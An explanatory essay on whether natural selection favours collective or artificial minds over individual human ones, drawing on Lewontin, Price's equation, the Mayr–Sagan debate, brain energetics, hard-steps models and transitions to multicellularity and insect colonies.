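# Does selection favour collective or artificial minds over individual human ones?

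## What does it mean for selection to favour a kind of mind?

Selection is the process by which variants that survive better or get copied more become more common. Since Darwin described it in living things, some biologists, philosophers, novelists and AI researchers have argued that it will eventually favour colonies, groups of people merged closely enough to think as one, software that can copy itself, or AI systems over individual human minds. In 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species*, the novelist Samuel Butler predicted that machines would one day hold "the real supremacy over the world", as the philosophers Boudry and Friederich recount in *The Selfish Machine*.

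In its plainest form the claim is about numbers. Several kinds of mind exist in the same world, one of them leaves more copies or descendants than the others, and over time it makes up a larger share of all the minds there are. ("Mind" is a loose word here. It covers anything that takes in information and acts on it, whether or not it feels anything.)

A mind can differ from an individual person's in three separate ways, and arguments on this subject often switch between them. It can be collective, with many members. It can be digital, running on computer chips instead of neurons. It can be non-human, neither a person nor made up of people.

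| Case | Collective or individual? | Digital or biological? | Human or non-human? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | Individual | Biological | Human |
| An ant colony | Collective | Biological | Non-human |
| A firm | Collective | Biological | Human |
| A single AI model | Individual | Digital | Non-human |
| A software copy of one person's brain (hypothetical) | Individual | Digital | Arguably human |
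| Many AI agents working together | Collective | Digital | Non-human |

Evidence that groups outcompete individuals would support the case for ant colonies and firms, but it would leave open whether digital minds will outcompete biological ones. If digital minds do win, they might still be copies of particular people. Some cases are also mixed, such as a firm whose staff hand half their work to software.

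### Lewontin's three conditions

Most discussions of what can undergo selection start from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions:

1. **Variation.** The individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
2. **Differences in fitness.** Different variants survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments.
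3. **Heredity.** Parents and offspring are alike in how much they contribute to later generations.

While these conditions hold, the population will evolve. They don't require genes, cells or living matter. Lewontin noted that the resemblance between parent and offspring could just as well come through culture, and that any entities with variation, reproduction and heritability may evolve, from molecules before the origin of life to whole ecosystems. Resources don't have to be scarce either. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can eat will still undergo selection if one divides faster than the other.

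So it is easy to say that selection *could* act on colonies, firms or programs, but harder to show that it does. Lewontin complained that biologists had accepted selection above the level of the organism with almost no direct evidence. The evidence has since improved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) cites laboratory, field and breeding experiments in which selection among groups changed populations very effectively.

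The three conditions also have known gaps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* collects the counterexamples. If two variants leave equally many offspring but one reproduces twice as fast, the population changes even though average offspring numbers do not differ. A population at a stable mixture of types can satisfy the conditions and not change. The philosopher Samir Okasha found a subtler problem, which matters for anything that copies itself unevenly. A type of firm might found many new firms on average, and those new firms might on average resemble it. The type would then meet the conditions for fitness and heredity, but it would not spread if the prolific parents had offspring quite unlike themselves and the faithful copies came from parents that founded only one or two firms. Okasha therefore asks for a direct link between how many offspring a parent has and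 what those offspring are like.

### Nature, breeders, markets and culture

The geneticist George Price wanted a definition of selection that would cover every science. *The Nature of Selection* (Price 1995), written around 1971 and published after his death, starts from two meanings of the word. In the older one, somebody picks out a subset, such as the good apples from a crate. In Darwin's, nobody needs to pick anything, and the result is a set of new individuals, the offspring. Price covered both by defining selection as any process that turns one set into a corresponding set in which the amounts are non-randomly related to some property of the originals. By this definition, selection operates on crystals in a solution, words in a language, rival hypotheses, firms and empires. Price deliberately left preferences and decisions out of the definition.

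For predicting what selection will produce, though, the decisions matter a great deal. Darwin himself led his readers from "methodical" selection, where a breeder has an aim in view, through "unconscious" selection, where people merely keep the animals they like, to natural selection, where there is no chooser. Boudry and Friederich point out that Lewontin's conditions hold in all three cases, and that the results can be opposite. In the wild, a drive to survive and gather resources nearly always pays. In many breeds of dog, people have killed the aggressive animals or kept them from breeding, and so meekness paid. The usual test of domestication is who controls reproduction. Animals that regain control of their own are feral. (Domesticated does not mean safe: people have bred fighting dogs too.)

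Markets fall somewhere in the middle. Products vary, most descend from earlier products, and buyers decide which lines continue. Each purchase is a choice, but together the purchases can produce an outcome nobody wanted. Culture is similarly mixed, since people copy songs, rituals and superstitions with little thought but also revise their traditions on purpose.

### What "favoured" means

Selection favours a variant when its characteristics cause it to leave more copies than its rivals. A variant can also spread by luck, especially in a small population, which biologists call drift. A variant's fitness is the expected rate at which it leaves copies. In everyday talk, "the fittest" suggests overall competitive superiority. Matthen and Ariew (2002) call this "vernacular fitness" and observe that it only ranks competitors and can't be used to work out how much a population will change. Neither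 notion of fitness is the same as ability. For example, a brilliant program that is expensive to run may leave fewer copies than a mediocre one that runs on a phone.

Fitness also depends on the environment, sometimes completely. Lewontin describes test-tube experiments by Sol Spiegelman's group in which bare RNA molecules evolved when supplied with raw materials and a copying enzyme. One mutant resisted a chemical that slows copying. Without the chemical, the mutant and the original both doubled every minute, so neither had an advantage. With the chemical, the original took 4.1 minutes to double and the mutant 2.0. After about eight minutes, one original molecule would have become four, and one mutant seventeen. We can't say which molecule selection favours without specifying what else is in the tube, and the same is true of kinds of mind and their environments.

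A trait can also spread because it tends to occur with another trait that selection favours. Price's example is a prospector who picks out ore by the colour of the gold in it. If silver tends to occur in the same rock, the prospector also comes home with a good deal of silver without having looked for it. A kind of mind might likewise become common because it accompanies some other feature, such as low running costs.

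A variant that selection favours is often not secure. Cancer cells outbreed their neighbours and can kill the body that both depend on. Lewontin describes a gene variant in mice that gets into more than half of the sperm of males carrying one copy. Mice with two copies die or are sterile, depending on the version. With the sterile versions, a small population can end up with only double carriers and go extinct, even while selection among sperm still favours the variant. The harm is milder in yeast. Some yeast cells break down sucrose for the whole colony, while "cheaters" eat the product without contributing. A colony can survive with a high proportion of cheaters, but physicists at MIT found that it withstands a sudden shock less well than a colony of contributors alone, as Technology Networks reported in *Cheaters Lessen Colony Survival Under Stress in Yeast Experiment*.

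### The Price equation

In these cases selection pulls one way inside a group or body and the other way between groups or bodies. To find out which pull wins, one has to measure both on the same scale, and Price's best-known result, Price (1970), makes that possible:

W ΔZ = Cov(wᵢ, zᵢ) + E(wᵢ Δzᵢ)

Here zᵢ is the amount of some trait in member *i* of the population, and wᵢ is that member's fitness, the number of offspring it leaves. Δzᵢ is the average trait of *i*'s offspring minus zᵢ. W is the average fitness, and ΔZ is the change in the population's average trait over one generation. E denotes an average. Cov, the covariance, is positive if members with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring, and negative if they tend to leave fewer. The change in the average trait, multiplied by average fitness, equals the covariance between trait and fitness plus the average change between parent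 and offspring, with each parent weighted by its number of offspring. The first term on the right is selection, and the second is imperfect transmission.

The equation isn't specific to genes. Price applied it to students whose chances of passing a course vary with IQ. The "members" don't have to be organisms either. Each *i* can be a group, with zᵢ the share of cooperators in it and wᵢ the average number of offspring per head. The first term then measures change *between* groups, which occurs when groups with more cooperators grow more or less than others. The second measures change *within* groups, as the share of cooperators in each rises or falls.

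Suppose there are two groups of ten. Group A has 8 cooperators, group B has 2, and the rest are selfish. Cooperators help everyone in their group but leave one fewer offspring as a result. If p is the group's share of cooperators, each cooperator leaves 5p offspring and each selfish member leaves 5p + 1. Offspring are the same type as their parents.

| | Group A | Group B | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
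| Cooperators and selfish members at the start | 8 and 2 | 2 and 8 | 10 and 10 |
| Share of cooperators at the start | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Offspring per cooperator | 4 | 1 | |
| Offspring per selfish member | 5 | 2 | |
| Cooperators and selfish members afterwards | 32 and 10 | 2 and 16 | 34 and 26 |
| Share of cooperators afterwards | 76% | 11% | 57% |

Cooperators become a smaller share of each group but a larger share of the total population, because group A, where most of them live, has grown from 10 to 42, while group B has grown only from 10 to 18.

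The equation quantifies each pull. Group A averages 4.2 offspring per head and group B 1.8, so the mean, W, is 3. The covariance between the groups' fitness and their share of cooperators is 0.36, and dividing by 3 gives a between-group term of +0.12. Within the groups, the share falls by 0.038 in A and by 0.089 in B. Multiplying each fall by its group's fitness gives 0.16 in both cases, and dividing by 3 gives a within-group term of about −0.053. The two terms add up to +0.067, which is the rise from 50% to 57%.

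The outcome depends on how the members are grouped. If the same twenty individuals are split into two groups with 5 cooperators each, the between-group term is zero, and cooperators drop from 50% to about 42% under the same rules of reproduction. If groups A and B keep growing separately, the overall share of cooperators climbs to about 64% by the third generation, then declines as selfish members take over within group A. For cooperators to keep their lead, something has to break up the groups and form new ones with different proportions of cooperators.

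Real bacteria behave this way. In *Simpson's Paradox in a Synthetic Microbial System*, Chuang, Rivoire and Leibler (2009) engineered two strains of *E. coli*. "Producers" released a molecule that switched on antibiotic resistance in any cell it reached, and "nonproducers" used the molecule without making it. The experimenters grew the strains together in the antibiotic, varying the starting proportions from tube to tube. The producers' share did not rise in any mixed tube. But tubes with more producers grew much more, so when the experimenters pooled the mixed tubes, the overall share of producers had risen, by 0.105 on average over 19 trials. Over repeated rounds of heavy dilution, which scattered a few founder cells at random into each of 288 wells, producers went from 10% of the population to over 95%. The effect disappears if the cultures grow until they stop, because they then reach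 similar sizes whatever their share of producers. The experiment is good evidence that the arithmetic can describe living things, but weaker evidence about how often the right conditions occur in nature, since the experimenters built the strains and pooled the tubes themselves.

### The unit, the inheritance and the selector

The example also applies to minds, with a kind of mind in place of "cooperator". Individual cooperators became more common, while the number of groups stayed at two. The example is therefore not evidence that selection favours collective minds. If the groups then dissolve, as they did in the *E. coli* experiment, only the types of group A's members survive. A world in which cooperative groups prosper might therefore fill up with cooperative individuals and contain no group minds.

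Philosophers disagree even about whether selection acts on the groups in models of this kind. Gildenhuys (2003), in *The Evolution of Altruism*, rejects the view that it does in a well-known model by Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith (2002) proved that models which assign fitness to groups are mathematically equivalent to models which do not, so the mathematics alone will not settle the disagreement.

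The question is hard partly because "unit of selection" has several meanings. The encyclopedia's entry on units and levels of selection separates four: the thing that interacts with the environment as a whole and does well or badly there, the thing that gets copied or reproduced, the thing that acquires adaptations, and the thing that benefits. One organism may be all four. In a market, a firm may succeed or fail as a whole, while a working method or a piece of software spreads from firm to firm and the shareholders benefit. The most common mistake in this area, according to the entry, is to infer that groups have evolved adaptations for acting as wholes because they do well or badly as wholes. Groups do sometimes evolve such adaptations, as the cells of a body have, but this takes more than the covariance in the example.

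Inheritance is no simpler. Human children are not exact copies of their parents, as the offspring in the example are, and firms, states and AI projects borrow freely from rivals that are not their parents. Some of these hardly reproduce and simply last and grow. For this reason Boudry and Friederich, following the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, count the growth of empires as a marginal case of Darwinian evolution. The philosopher François Papale has restated Lewontin's conditions so that they no longer require reproduction. If persistence alone counts, selection could favour a single long-lived mind that never copies itself; otherwise that mind falls outside the theory, however powerful it becomes.

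The example also doesn't specify who or what set the rule that a cooperator leaves 5p offspring. In a pond, predators, food and weather would set it. Breeders set it for dogs, and buyers set it for commercial products, often based on little besides price. When people do the selecting, they can in principle change the rule, provided they still control which variants get copied.

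## Does natural selection favour intelligence at all?

In 1995 the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr and the astronomer Carl Sagan debated whether it was worth listening for radio signals from other civilisations. Mayr and Sagan (1996), in *A Debate Between Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan*, agreed that planets were plentiful and that life had probably started on many of them. They disagreed about what happens next, and in particular about whether selection tends to turn simple life into minds that can build a radio telescope. ("Intelligence" has no standard definition. Here it means solving problems flexibly, whether or not consciousness comes with it.)

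Mayr argued that traits favoured by selection evolve repeatedly, as eyes and bioluminescence each did scores of times, whereas high intelligence evolved only once. Mayr guessed that Earth has had perhaps 50 billion species, given some 30 million alive today and an average species lifetime of 100,000 years, and only one of them founded a civilisation. Bacteria and their relatives were the only life on Earth for 2 billion years without becoming intelligent, and no plant or fungus ever did either. Mayr credited intelligence to only one of the dozens of main animal lineages, the one that includes the vertebrates.

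Mayr saw two possible reasons why high intelligence is rare. Perhaps selection doesn't favour it, since millions of species survive without it. Or perhaps it is extraordinarily difficult to acquire. Mayr moved between the two during the debate, but they are different claims. Selection can only act on variants that arise, so a trait could spread every time it appeared and still be rare because it almost never appeared.

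Sagan replied that the search was for any creature that could build a radio telescope, not for humans in particular. It could live on land, in the sea or in the air. Many evolutionary routes might lead to such a creature, so even if each was unlikely, their combined probability could be substantial. He also thought that "other things being equal, it is better to be smart than to be stupid", and that the fossil record showed an overall trend towards intelligence.

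His best point was that intelligence's success rate depends on what we count. It has succeeded once in 50 billion attempts if we count species, but once in one attempt, with time to spare, if we count planets known to have life. If one planet is too few to generalise from, we can't generalise from Mayr's figure either.

Neither count gives a usable probability. The fifty billion species are not independent trials, because an oak has no nerve cells to build on, and two closely related beetles inherit much the same small brain. Sagan also pointed out that early microbes are our ancestors, so some of the species Mayr counted as failures did lead to intelligence. The count of one planet out of one is no better, because people could only have held this debate on a planet where intelligence had evolved, however rare such planets are.

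### The price of a brain

Sagan's "other things being equal" leaves out most of the difficulty, because a better brain uses more energy. Most mammals spend 3–4% of their resting energy on the brain, monkeys and apes about 8%, and adult humans 20–25%, according to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*. The adult human brain is only 2% of body weight. The brain uses about 87% of resting energy in newborns and 44% in five-year-olds. *From fossils to mind* puts the share above 60% during the stage of childhood when the brain is forming the most connections.

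Larger brains do not seem to use less energy per neuron. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* reports that a brain's energy use rises in proportion to its number of neurons, and a human brain has about ten times as many as a rodent brain of the same size would have. *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes* notes that bodies do not reduce the brain's energy supply during starvation, and that interrupting it generally does lasting harm.

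Large brains also slow children's growth in *A model for brain life history evolution*, which calculates how best to divide energy between growing a brain and growing a body. In the model, maintaining the brain leaves less energy for everything else, so the body grows slowly until all the energy for growth goes to it, and then has a growth spurt. Large brains also make birth difficult, because a human baby's head fits tightly in its mother's pelvis. Much of the brain's growth therefore has to happen after birth, while the infant is helpless. Mayr cited a suggestion that our ancestors first had to stop living in trees, so that mothers had their arms free to carry such infants.

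A larger brain pays, then, only if the flexible behaviour it allows adds more surviving offspring than the same energy would have added if spent on something else, such as muscle, fat or simply more young. Suppose an animal can raise ten small-brained young, of which two survive to breed. If larger-brained young cost twice as much, it can raise only five, and more than two of those five must survive. Their chance of survival has to rise from 20% to over 40%. That might happen where food is hard to find and skill helps in finding it. A sponge, which sits in one place and sifts its food from sea water, would get nothing for its money. (In Bruce Sterling's story "Swarm", an alien colony produces an intelligent member only when it is under threat.)

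Song, Griesser and van Schaik (2025), in *Parental investment and body temperature explain encephalization in vertebrates*, tested this sort of reasoning on data from more than 2,500 species. They expected large brains where parents can produce large young, and where bodies are warm, because a brain uses a bigger share of a cold body's energy. As predicted, large newborns and warm bodies each went with larger brains across vertebrates, and species with both had larger brains still. In the cold-blooded groups they tested, brain size and newborn size did not evolve together in species that abandon their eggs. For a given body size, the average bird or mammal has a brain about ten times as large as a cold-blooded vertebrate's. Differences in how useful a brain is can't easily explain this, since even birds and mammals with the simplest diets and social lives have larger brains than fishes with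 more complicated ones. These are correlations between species, but they suggest that many animals would benefit from a bigger brain but can't meet its energy needs.

Breeding experiments come closer to showing cause and effect, but their results are mixed. In *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*, Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) defended their finding that female guppies bred for large brains beat small-brained ones at a learning task, after critics had questioned whether brain size was the reason. A different learning test on guppies bred in the same way found no link between brain size and learning strategies (*Brain size does not predict learning strategies*). Brain size did affect survival under threat from predators, but only in females (*Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat*), so the benefit of a larger brain can differ even between the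 sexes of one species.

It is also unclear what animals give up to have larger brains. Kotrschal, Corral‐Lopez and colleagues (2015), in *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity*, describe guppy lines in which larger brains went with smaller guts. *Physical Activity Protects the Human Brain against Metabolic Stress* describes a survey of 100 mammal species that found no such trade-off, but did find that larger-brained species carried less fat.

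### Crows, octopuses and other clever animals

Mayr took the repeated evolution of eyes, which biologists call convergence, as proof that selection favours eyes. If intelligence has also evolved repeatedly, his second premise looks weaker. Mayr found "rudiments" of intelligence in ravens, parrots, porpoises, monkeys and apes. Sagan added that chimpanzees and bonobos make tools for future use, and that a bonobo named Kanzi had worked out how to make stone tools. In *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2025), Mills, Macalady and colleagues point to tool use in crows and octopuses, and to wolves and dogs that follow another animal's gaze. They also cite a comparative study by Roth and Dicke, who found no higher mental ability in humans without some precursor in other animals.

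Some of these cases are better evidence than others. Apes are our close relatives and inherited much of their brain from ancestors we share, so they add little to the count of separate origins. Porpoises and other cetaceans evolved separately from us, but they also started with a mammal's brain, a warm body and large young. Crows are better evidence because birds and mammals diverged so long ago. The octopus is the best evidence because it is a cold-blooded mollusc, and its last common ancestor with us was presumably a tiny marine worm with little intelligence. Mayr had restricted intelligence to warm-blooded animals and allowed the octopus and its relatives only "doubtfully".

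Selection has favoured moderate intelligence several times, in animals with very different bodies. This doesn't mean that crows or octopuses are evolving towards human-level intelligence. Each lineage may have a point beyond which a larger brain does more harm than good, and most clever animals may already have reached it. Larger brains may have remained beneficial in humans partly because people inherit skills and knowledge as well as brains, which increases the benefit of learning well. Convergence shows that the ingredients of human intelligence are fairly common, but the combination that produced a civilisation is so far known from only one species.

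### Hard steps

If that combination is very hard to acquire, when it arose might be a clue. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans had appeared nearly halfway through the Sun's main lifetime of about 10 billion years. This seemed odd, because he saw no reason for evolution and the burning of a star to take similar amounts of time.

Carter asked how long evolution would take, on average, to produce intelligent observers if it had unlimited time. If the answer were much less than the Sun's lifetime, we should have appeared earlier. If the two were about equal, that would be an unexplained coincidence. If the answer were much more, most planets would never produce observers. On the few that did, observers would have to appear before their star died, often late in its life. Carter chose this last option and concluded that our history included one or two "hard steps", each unlikely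 to happen in the time available. He proposed the origin of the genetic code and a final breakthrough in the brain as candidates.

The mathematics is simple. Take a single step with a one-in-a-million chance of happening in any billion years. On the rare planets where it does happen, it is about as likely to come in the first billion years as in the last, so on average it comes halfway through. Making the step a thousand times less likely leaves that average where it was. For *n* hard steps that must happen in order on a planet habitable for a time *T*, Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, gives the average date of step *m*, on planets that complete them all:

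average date of step *m* = *mT* / (*n* + 1)

The last of four steps therefore comes, on average, four-fifths of the way through a planet's habitable lifetime. Carter's figures, 4.5 billion years out of 10, put us about halfway through, which fits one step. Later studies lowered the estimate of Earth's habitable lifetime to 5 or 6 billion years, which puts us about four-fifths of the way through and raises the best fit to four steps.

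Watson then allows for waiting times. For example, after bacteria evolved the kind of photosynthesis that releases oxygen, the gas took hundreds of millions of years to build up in the air. If such delays add up to *D*, the last of *n* steps comes on average at (*nT* + *D*) / (*n* + 1). With *T* at 5.7 billion years and *D* at 1.5 billion, the average is 4.3 billion years for two steps and 4.65 billion for three. Humans appeared at about 4.56 billion years, so Watson settles on two or three steps, counting the appearance of humans as the last.

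Mills and colleagues doubt that there were any hard steps. The usual candidates are the origins of life, oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, cells with a nucleus, animals and *Homo sapiens*. People think these were improbable mainly because each seems to have happened only once, but an event can also look unique for other reasons, since rival versions may have died out and left no trace. The ancestors of plants and algae turned a captured bacterium into a permanent photosynthetic organ, and an amoeba called *Paulinella* did something similar 90 to 140 million years ago. Biologists long thought that only the first case had occurred. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would not know they had existed.

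The first intelligent species may also prevent others from evolving, by filling the niche or by changing the environment so that no other species can develop intelligence in the same way. Humans may have done this to their nearest relatives, though whether they drove the Neanderthals to extinction is debated. Sagan similarly argued that the Aztecs might eventually have built radio telescopes if Europeans had not destroyed their civilisation.

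Mills and colleagues attribute our late arrival to a lack of oxygen. Humans need at least 53–59% of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and the air did not reliably contain that much until about 400 million years ago. Nothing like us could have lived here for the first 91% of Earth's history, even if it could otherwise have evolved easily.

That explains the first 91% better than the remaining 9%. Watson sees no fundamental reason why a technological species couldn't have arisen at any time in the last 500 million years, so he still counts human abilities as an unlikely step. But if the biosphere lasts roughly another billion years, as Mills and colleagues estimate, we arrived less than a third of the way through the period when creatures like us could live here. That timing could reflect either an easy step or a hard one that happened early on a lucky planet.

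We can't decide between them from one date, because the spread around Watson's averages is so wide that a single planet could fit several values of *n*. Mills and colleagues don't know whether Earth's oxygen rose at a typical speed, and they don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. Other planets could help, since Watson expects almost none to have oxygen-rich air produced by life, while Mills and colleagues expect many Earth-like planets to have it once they are old enough. But a planet can have plenty of oxygen and no life more intelligent than algae. To learn whether minds like ours usually follow, astronomers would have to find signs of technology, or search many suitable planets and find none.

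### Success by what measure?

Whether intelligence has been a success on Earth depends on how we measure success. Organisms without brains have done extremely well by both number of species and biomass, the total weight of living matter. Mills and colleagues cite figures of more than 500,000 species of land plants and about 7,000 of mammals, while only one species of human is alive today. Plants far outweigh all animals combined, and so do bacteria.

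Humans look more successful when compared with similar animals. People and their livestock together outweigh all wild mammals, and no other large animal has spread so widely so quickly. Humans rank lower when success is measured by how long a form of life has lasted. *Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 300,000 years, while some living cyanobacteria, the bacteria that first filled the air with oxygen, closely resemble fossils about 950 million years old.

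Sagan thought selection would favour intelligence in the long run, because only a technological species can deflect an asteroid, and every long-lived civilisation will eventually have to. Mayr answered that surviving earlier impacts would not have selected for skill in electronics. He was right about how the ability could arise, since selection can't adapt a species to a danger it hasn't met. But a civilisation that already had the technology might well outlast one that didn't.

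### Does evolution tend towards greater minds?

The trend Sagan saw in the fossils could have arisen without a general pressure towards intelligence. Life began without brains, so the maximum level of intelligence could only rise from there. Even if lineages gained and lost intelligence equally often, the maximum would tend to rise as life diversified, while most species would still have little intelligence.

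Song and colleagues note that brains grew in some vertebrate classes and hardly at all in others. Brains have also shrunk in two groups of rodents, in which animals living high in the mountains have smaller brains than their relatives lower down. *Counter-gradient variation and the expensive tissue hypothesis explain parallel brain size reductions* suggests that brain tissue uses more energy there than its benefits justify. *Homo naledi* and *Homo floresiensis* both lived late in the history of our own genus, with less than half our brain mass.

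Biology therefore supports the claim that selection increases intelligence where the benefits to reproduction outweigh the drawbacks. It gives little support to the broader idea that evolution tends towards ever greater minds. Anyone who predicts that greater minds will replace ours has to show that the benefits would outweigh the drawbacks for those minds in their environment. For a brain, the drawbacks are the food it needs, a difficult birth and a long childhood, and a mind on computer chips would have different ones.

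## When does selection turn many individuals into one?

Every animal with a brain is a collective of cells whose distant ancestors lived alone, and nearly all of those cells contain the descendants of bacteria that once lived alone too. Biologists call this kind of change a transition in individuality. Independent units become parts of a new unit, and selection then acts on the new unit as a whole. These transitions are the clearest cases of selection favouring collectives, so they are a good guide to whether people, or people joined with AI, could undergo one too.

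At several points in the history of life, things that could once reproduce independently became able to reproduce only as parts of something larger. The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry called these changes "major transitions" in 1995. Their original list of eight, which *Early evolution without a tree of life* reproduces, begins with replicating molecules in compartments and ends with human societies. It also includes events of a different sort, such as the origin of sex, and critics objected that the list had no single theme. People in human societies still have children of their own, and Mills and colleagues note that these societies don't fit the pattern of free-living units merging into a higher-level individual.

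Four of the transitions do fit. Genes that had copied themselves separately became linked in chromosomes, and *Transitions in cognitive evolution* suggests that linkage may have spread because genes that replicate together have less scope for conflict. An archaeon, a single-celled organism that looks much like a bacterium, merged with a bacterium to form the complex cell from which animals, plants and fungi descend. The bacterium became the mitochondrion, which supplies the cell with energy. Science Media Centre Spain's *A Spanish study published in Nature reimagines the origin of our cells* describes evidence that at least two other bacteria contributed, in a long and gradual process. Later, cells that stayed together after dividing formed bodies, and some insects formed colonies in which most members never breed.

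The biologist David Queller sorted these mergers by whether the partners were relatives. In "fraternal" transitions, such as the origins of bodies and colonies, relatives stay together, and the difficulty is evolving a way for the whole group to reproduce. In "egalitarian" transitions, such as the origin of the complex cell, the partners are unrelated. Each can already reproduce, and the difficulty is keeping the partnership together from one generation to the next. Egalitarian partners can still end up unequal. The mitochondrion, for example, has lost most of its genes.

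### Hamilton's rule

A worker ant usually leaves no offspring, so it is puzzling that selection could favour becoming one. The biologist William Hamilton's answer was that a worker shares genes with the relatives it helps to raise. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, gives his rule for a daughter who can either stay and help her mother or leave and breed. Selection favours staying when

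*b* × *r*(siblings) > *c* × *r*(offspring)

Here *b* is the number of extra siblings she raises by helping, and *c* is the number of offspring she loses by not breeding. Relatedness, *r*, measures how likely two relatives are to share a gene through common descent. It is 0.5 between parent and child and between full siblings, and 0.25 between half-siblings.

Suppose a young wasp could raise four offspring alone, or help her mother raise five more young than the mother would manage without her. If those young are her full siblings, helping scores 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 and breeding scores 4 × 0.5 = 2, so selection favours staying. If the mother has taken a new mate, the young are half-siblings and helping scores only 1.25. Selection would then favour helping only if the daughter added more than eight siblings. Gene variants that lead wasps to stay become more common in the first case and less common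 in the second.

In ants, bees and wasps, unfertilised eggs become males. This makes a female's relatedness 0.75 to her full sisters and 0.25 to her brothers, but the average is still 0.5. The mother's lifelong monogamy matters more. Termite queens stay with their first partner, and in the lineages where ants, bees and wasps evolved distinct workers, the founding queen mated with one male at the start of her adult life. A daughter of such a queen can help for years and the young will still be her full siblings, so helping needs to be only slightly more productive than breeding for selection to favour it.

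Many human families meet the relatedness condition too, but most children still grow up and leave. Sterile workers can evolve only if helping is also more productive than breeding, generation after generation.

The biologist Koos Boomsma concluded from the equal relatedness of siblings and offspring that there was no conflict to resolve when bodies and colonies first arose. Bourke agrees about bodies, because the cells of a new body are clones. Their relatedness to each other and to each other's descendants is 1, so a cell's genes do equally well whichever cell becomes the egg. In an insect family, a worker's genes do equally well whether she raises siblings or offspring, but other decisions can cause conflict. If she replaces her mother as queen, she loses nothing by having offspring instead of siblings. But her mother gets grandchildren (relatedness 0.25) instead of offspring (0.5), and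 the other workers get nieces and nephews instead of siblings, so the rest of the family has a reason to oppose the change. By this reasoning, it is harder for a family to become one individual than for a clone, and harder still for a group of strangers.

### Starting from a single cell

In the earlier example of two groups, selfish members became more common within each group because both groups contained selfish and unselfish members. When a group grows from one cell, its members are genetically identical apart from new mutations, so nearly all the variation is between groups, and selection acts there. Biologists call this narrowing to a single founder a bottleneck. Colonies founded by one queen with one mate go through a less strict bottleneck.

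Ratcliff, Denison and colleagues (2012), in *Experimental evolution of multicellularity*, watched a bottleneck appear in the laboratory. They grew baker's yeast, which normally lives as single cells, in tubes of liquid. Each day they started the next culture with whatever had sunk to the bottom. Clumps sink faster than single cells, so this selected for yeast that formed them. One tube contained clumps after fewer than 30 transfers, and all did within 60, according to Quanta Magazine's *Single Cells Evolve Large Multicellular Forms in Just Two Years* (2021). Sixty days is roughly 350 to 400 generations of yeast.

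A single mutation disabled a gene called *ACE2*, so daughter cells stayed attached to their mothers after dividing and formed branching clusters, which the team called snowflake yeast. As a cluster grows, its cells press against each other until a branch snaps off and starts a new cluster. *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast* explains that each new cluster passes through a genetic bottleneck of one cell, so the cells in a cluster are typically clones. Because the cluster's shape creates this bottleneck, snowflake yeast need no special defences against cheats.

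The result has held up in another species. *Synergistic cooperation promotes multicellular performance and unicellular free-rider persistence* describes ten populations of a dairy yeast that diverged from baker's yeast about 100 million years ago. Each day, the experimenters let the cultures settle for seven minutes and kept the bottom 6.7% of each. All ten populations had evolved clusters by the tenth round, after about 70 generations, although single-celled free-riders persisted alongside them.

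These experiments show that the first step towards a body can be quick when selection favours larger size every day, but not how often this happens in nature. *Oxygen suppression of macroscopic multicellularity* stresses that settling is a way to select on size and isn't meant to copy any particular natural pressure.

A group that performs better is not necessarily closer to being an individual. *Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles* compares snowflake yeast with "floc", a yeast that forms clumps when separate cells stick together. Over 24 weeks of selection for sinking speed, across 40 populations, floc's speed increased 12-fold and snowflake yeast's only 1.3-fold. But floc clumps assemble as they sink, so a clump has no clear parent to resemble. Snowflake yeast is therefore the better candidate for a new individual, even though it improved less in the trait under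 selection.

### Cheap workers

Snowflake cells are all much alike. In more advanced collectives the members specialise, and the most important division of labour is between those that reproduce and those that don't. Once workers grow up physically unable to mate, they can no longer leave and start families, and Boomsma dates the transition from this point. Bourke thinks the transition may be gradual, since the workers of bumblebees and some wasps still have the organ that queens use to store sperm, and few ant species have workers without ovaries.

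Selection can then reshape workers to suit the colony. In *The evolution of cheaper workers facilitated larger societies and accelerated diversification*, Matte, Guénard and colleagues (2025) measured how much of an ant's body is cuticle, the outer armour that protects an insect. Cuticle uses a lot of nitrogen and other scarce nutrients, so a colony needs less of them to raise a thinly armoured worker. A computer program measured the volume of cuticle in three-dimensional X-ray scans of 880 specimens from 507 species. Cuticle made up between 6.6% and 35% of a worker's body volume, depending on the species.

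Across 325 species, workers in larger colonies had thinner armour for their body size. Colony size accounted for 44% of the statistical model's explanatory power, more than diet, climate or any other factor. Workers in larger colonies were, if anything, larger, not smaller as some biologists had expected. Matte and colleagues suggest a feedback loop. Workers that take fewer resources to produce allow a bigger colony, which has other ways to protect itself, so each worker needs less armour.

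The study compares living species, so it can't easily separate cause from effect. Across 172 species, causal models in which thin armour leads to large colonies fitted only slightly better than models of the reverse. Lineages with thin armour also split into new species faster, but colony size had no detectable link with the rate of splitting. The study also shows that a collective can succeed with workers that are individually weaker and easier to replace.

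### Egg-laying workers and cancer

Even workers that cannot mate can often lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. A worker's relatedness to her own son is 0.5, against 0.25 to a brother, so she gains by laying. Her relatedness to other workers' sons depends on how many mates the queen had. If the queen had one mate, all workers are full sisters, and a sister's son (0.375) is a closer relative than a brother. If she had many, most workers are half-sisters. A half-sister's son has a relatedness of only 0.125, so workers do better to raise the queen's sons and stop one another from breeding, which biologists call worker policing. Workers therefore evolve more easily when queens have one mate, and their breeding can be easier to suppress if later descendants of those queens have several.

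Where control fails, the colony loses labour. Bourke describes workers that change how much they work in anticipation of laying eggs, and others that leave the colony to produce males elsewhere. In some species, workers kill the queen.

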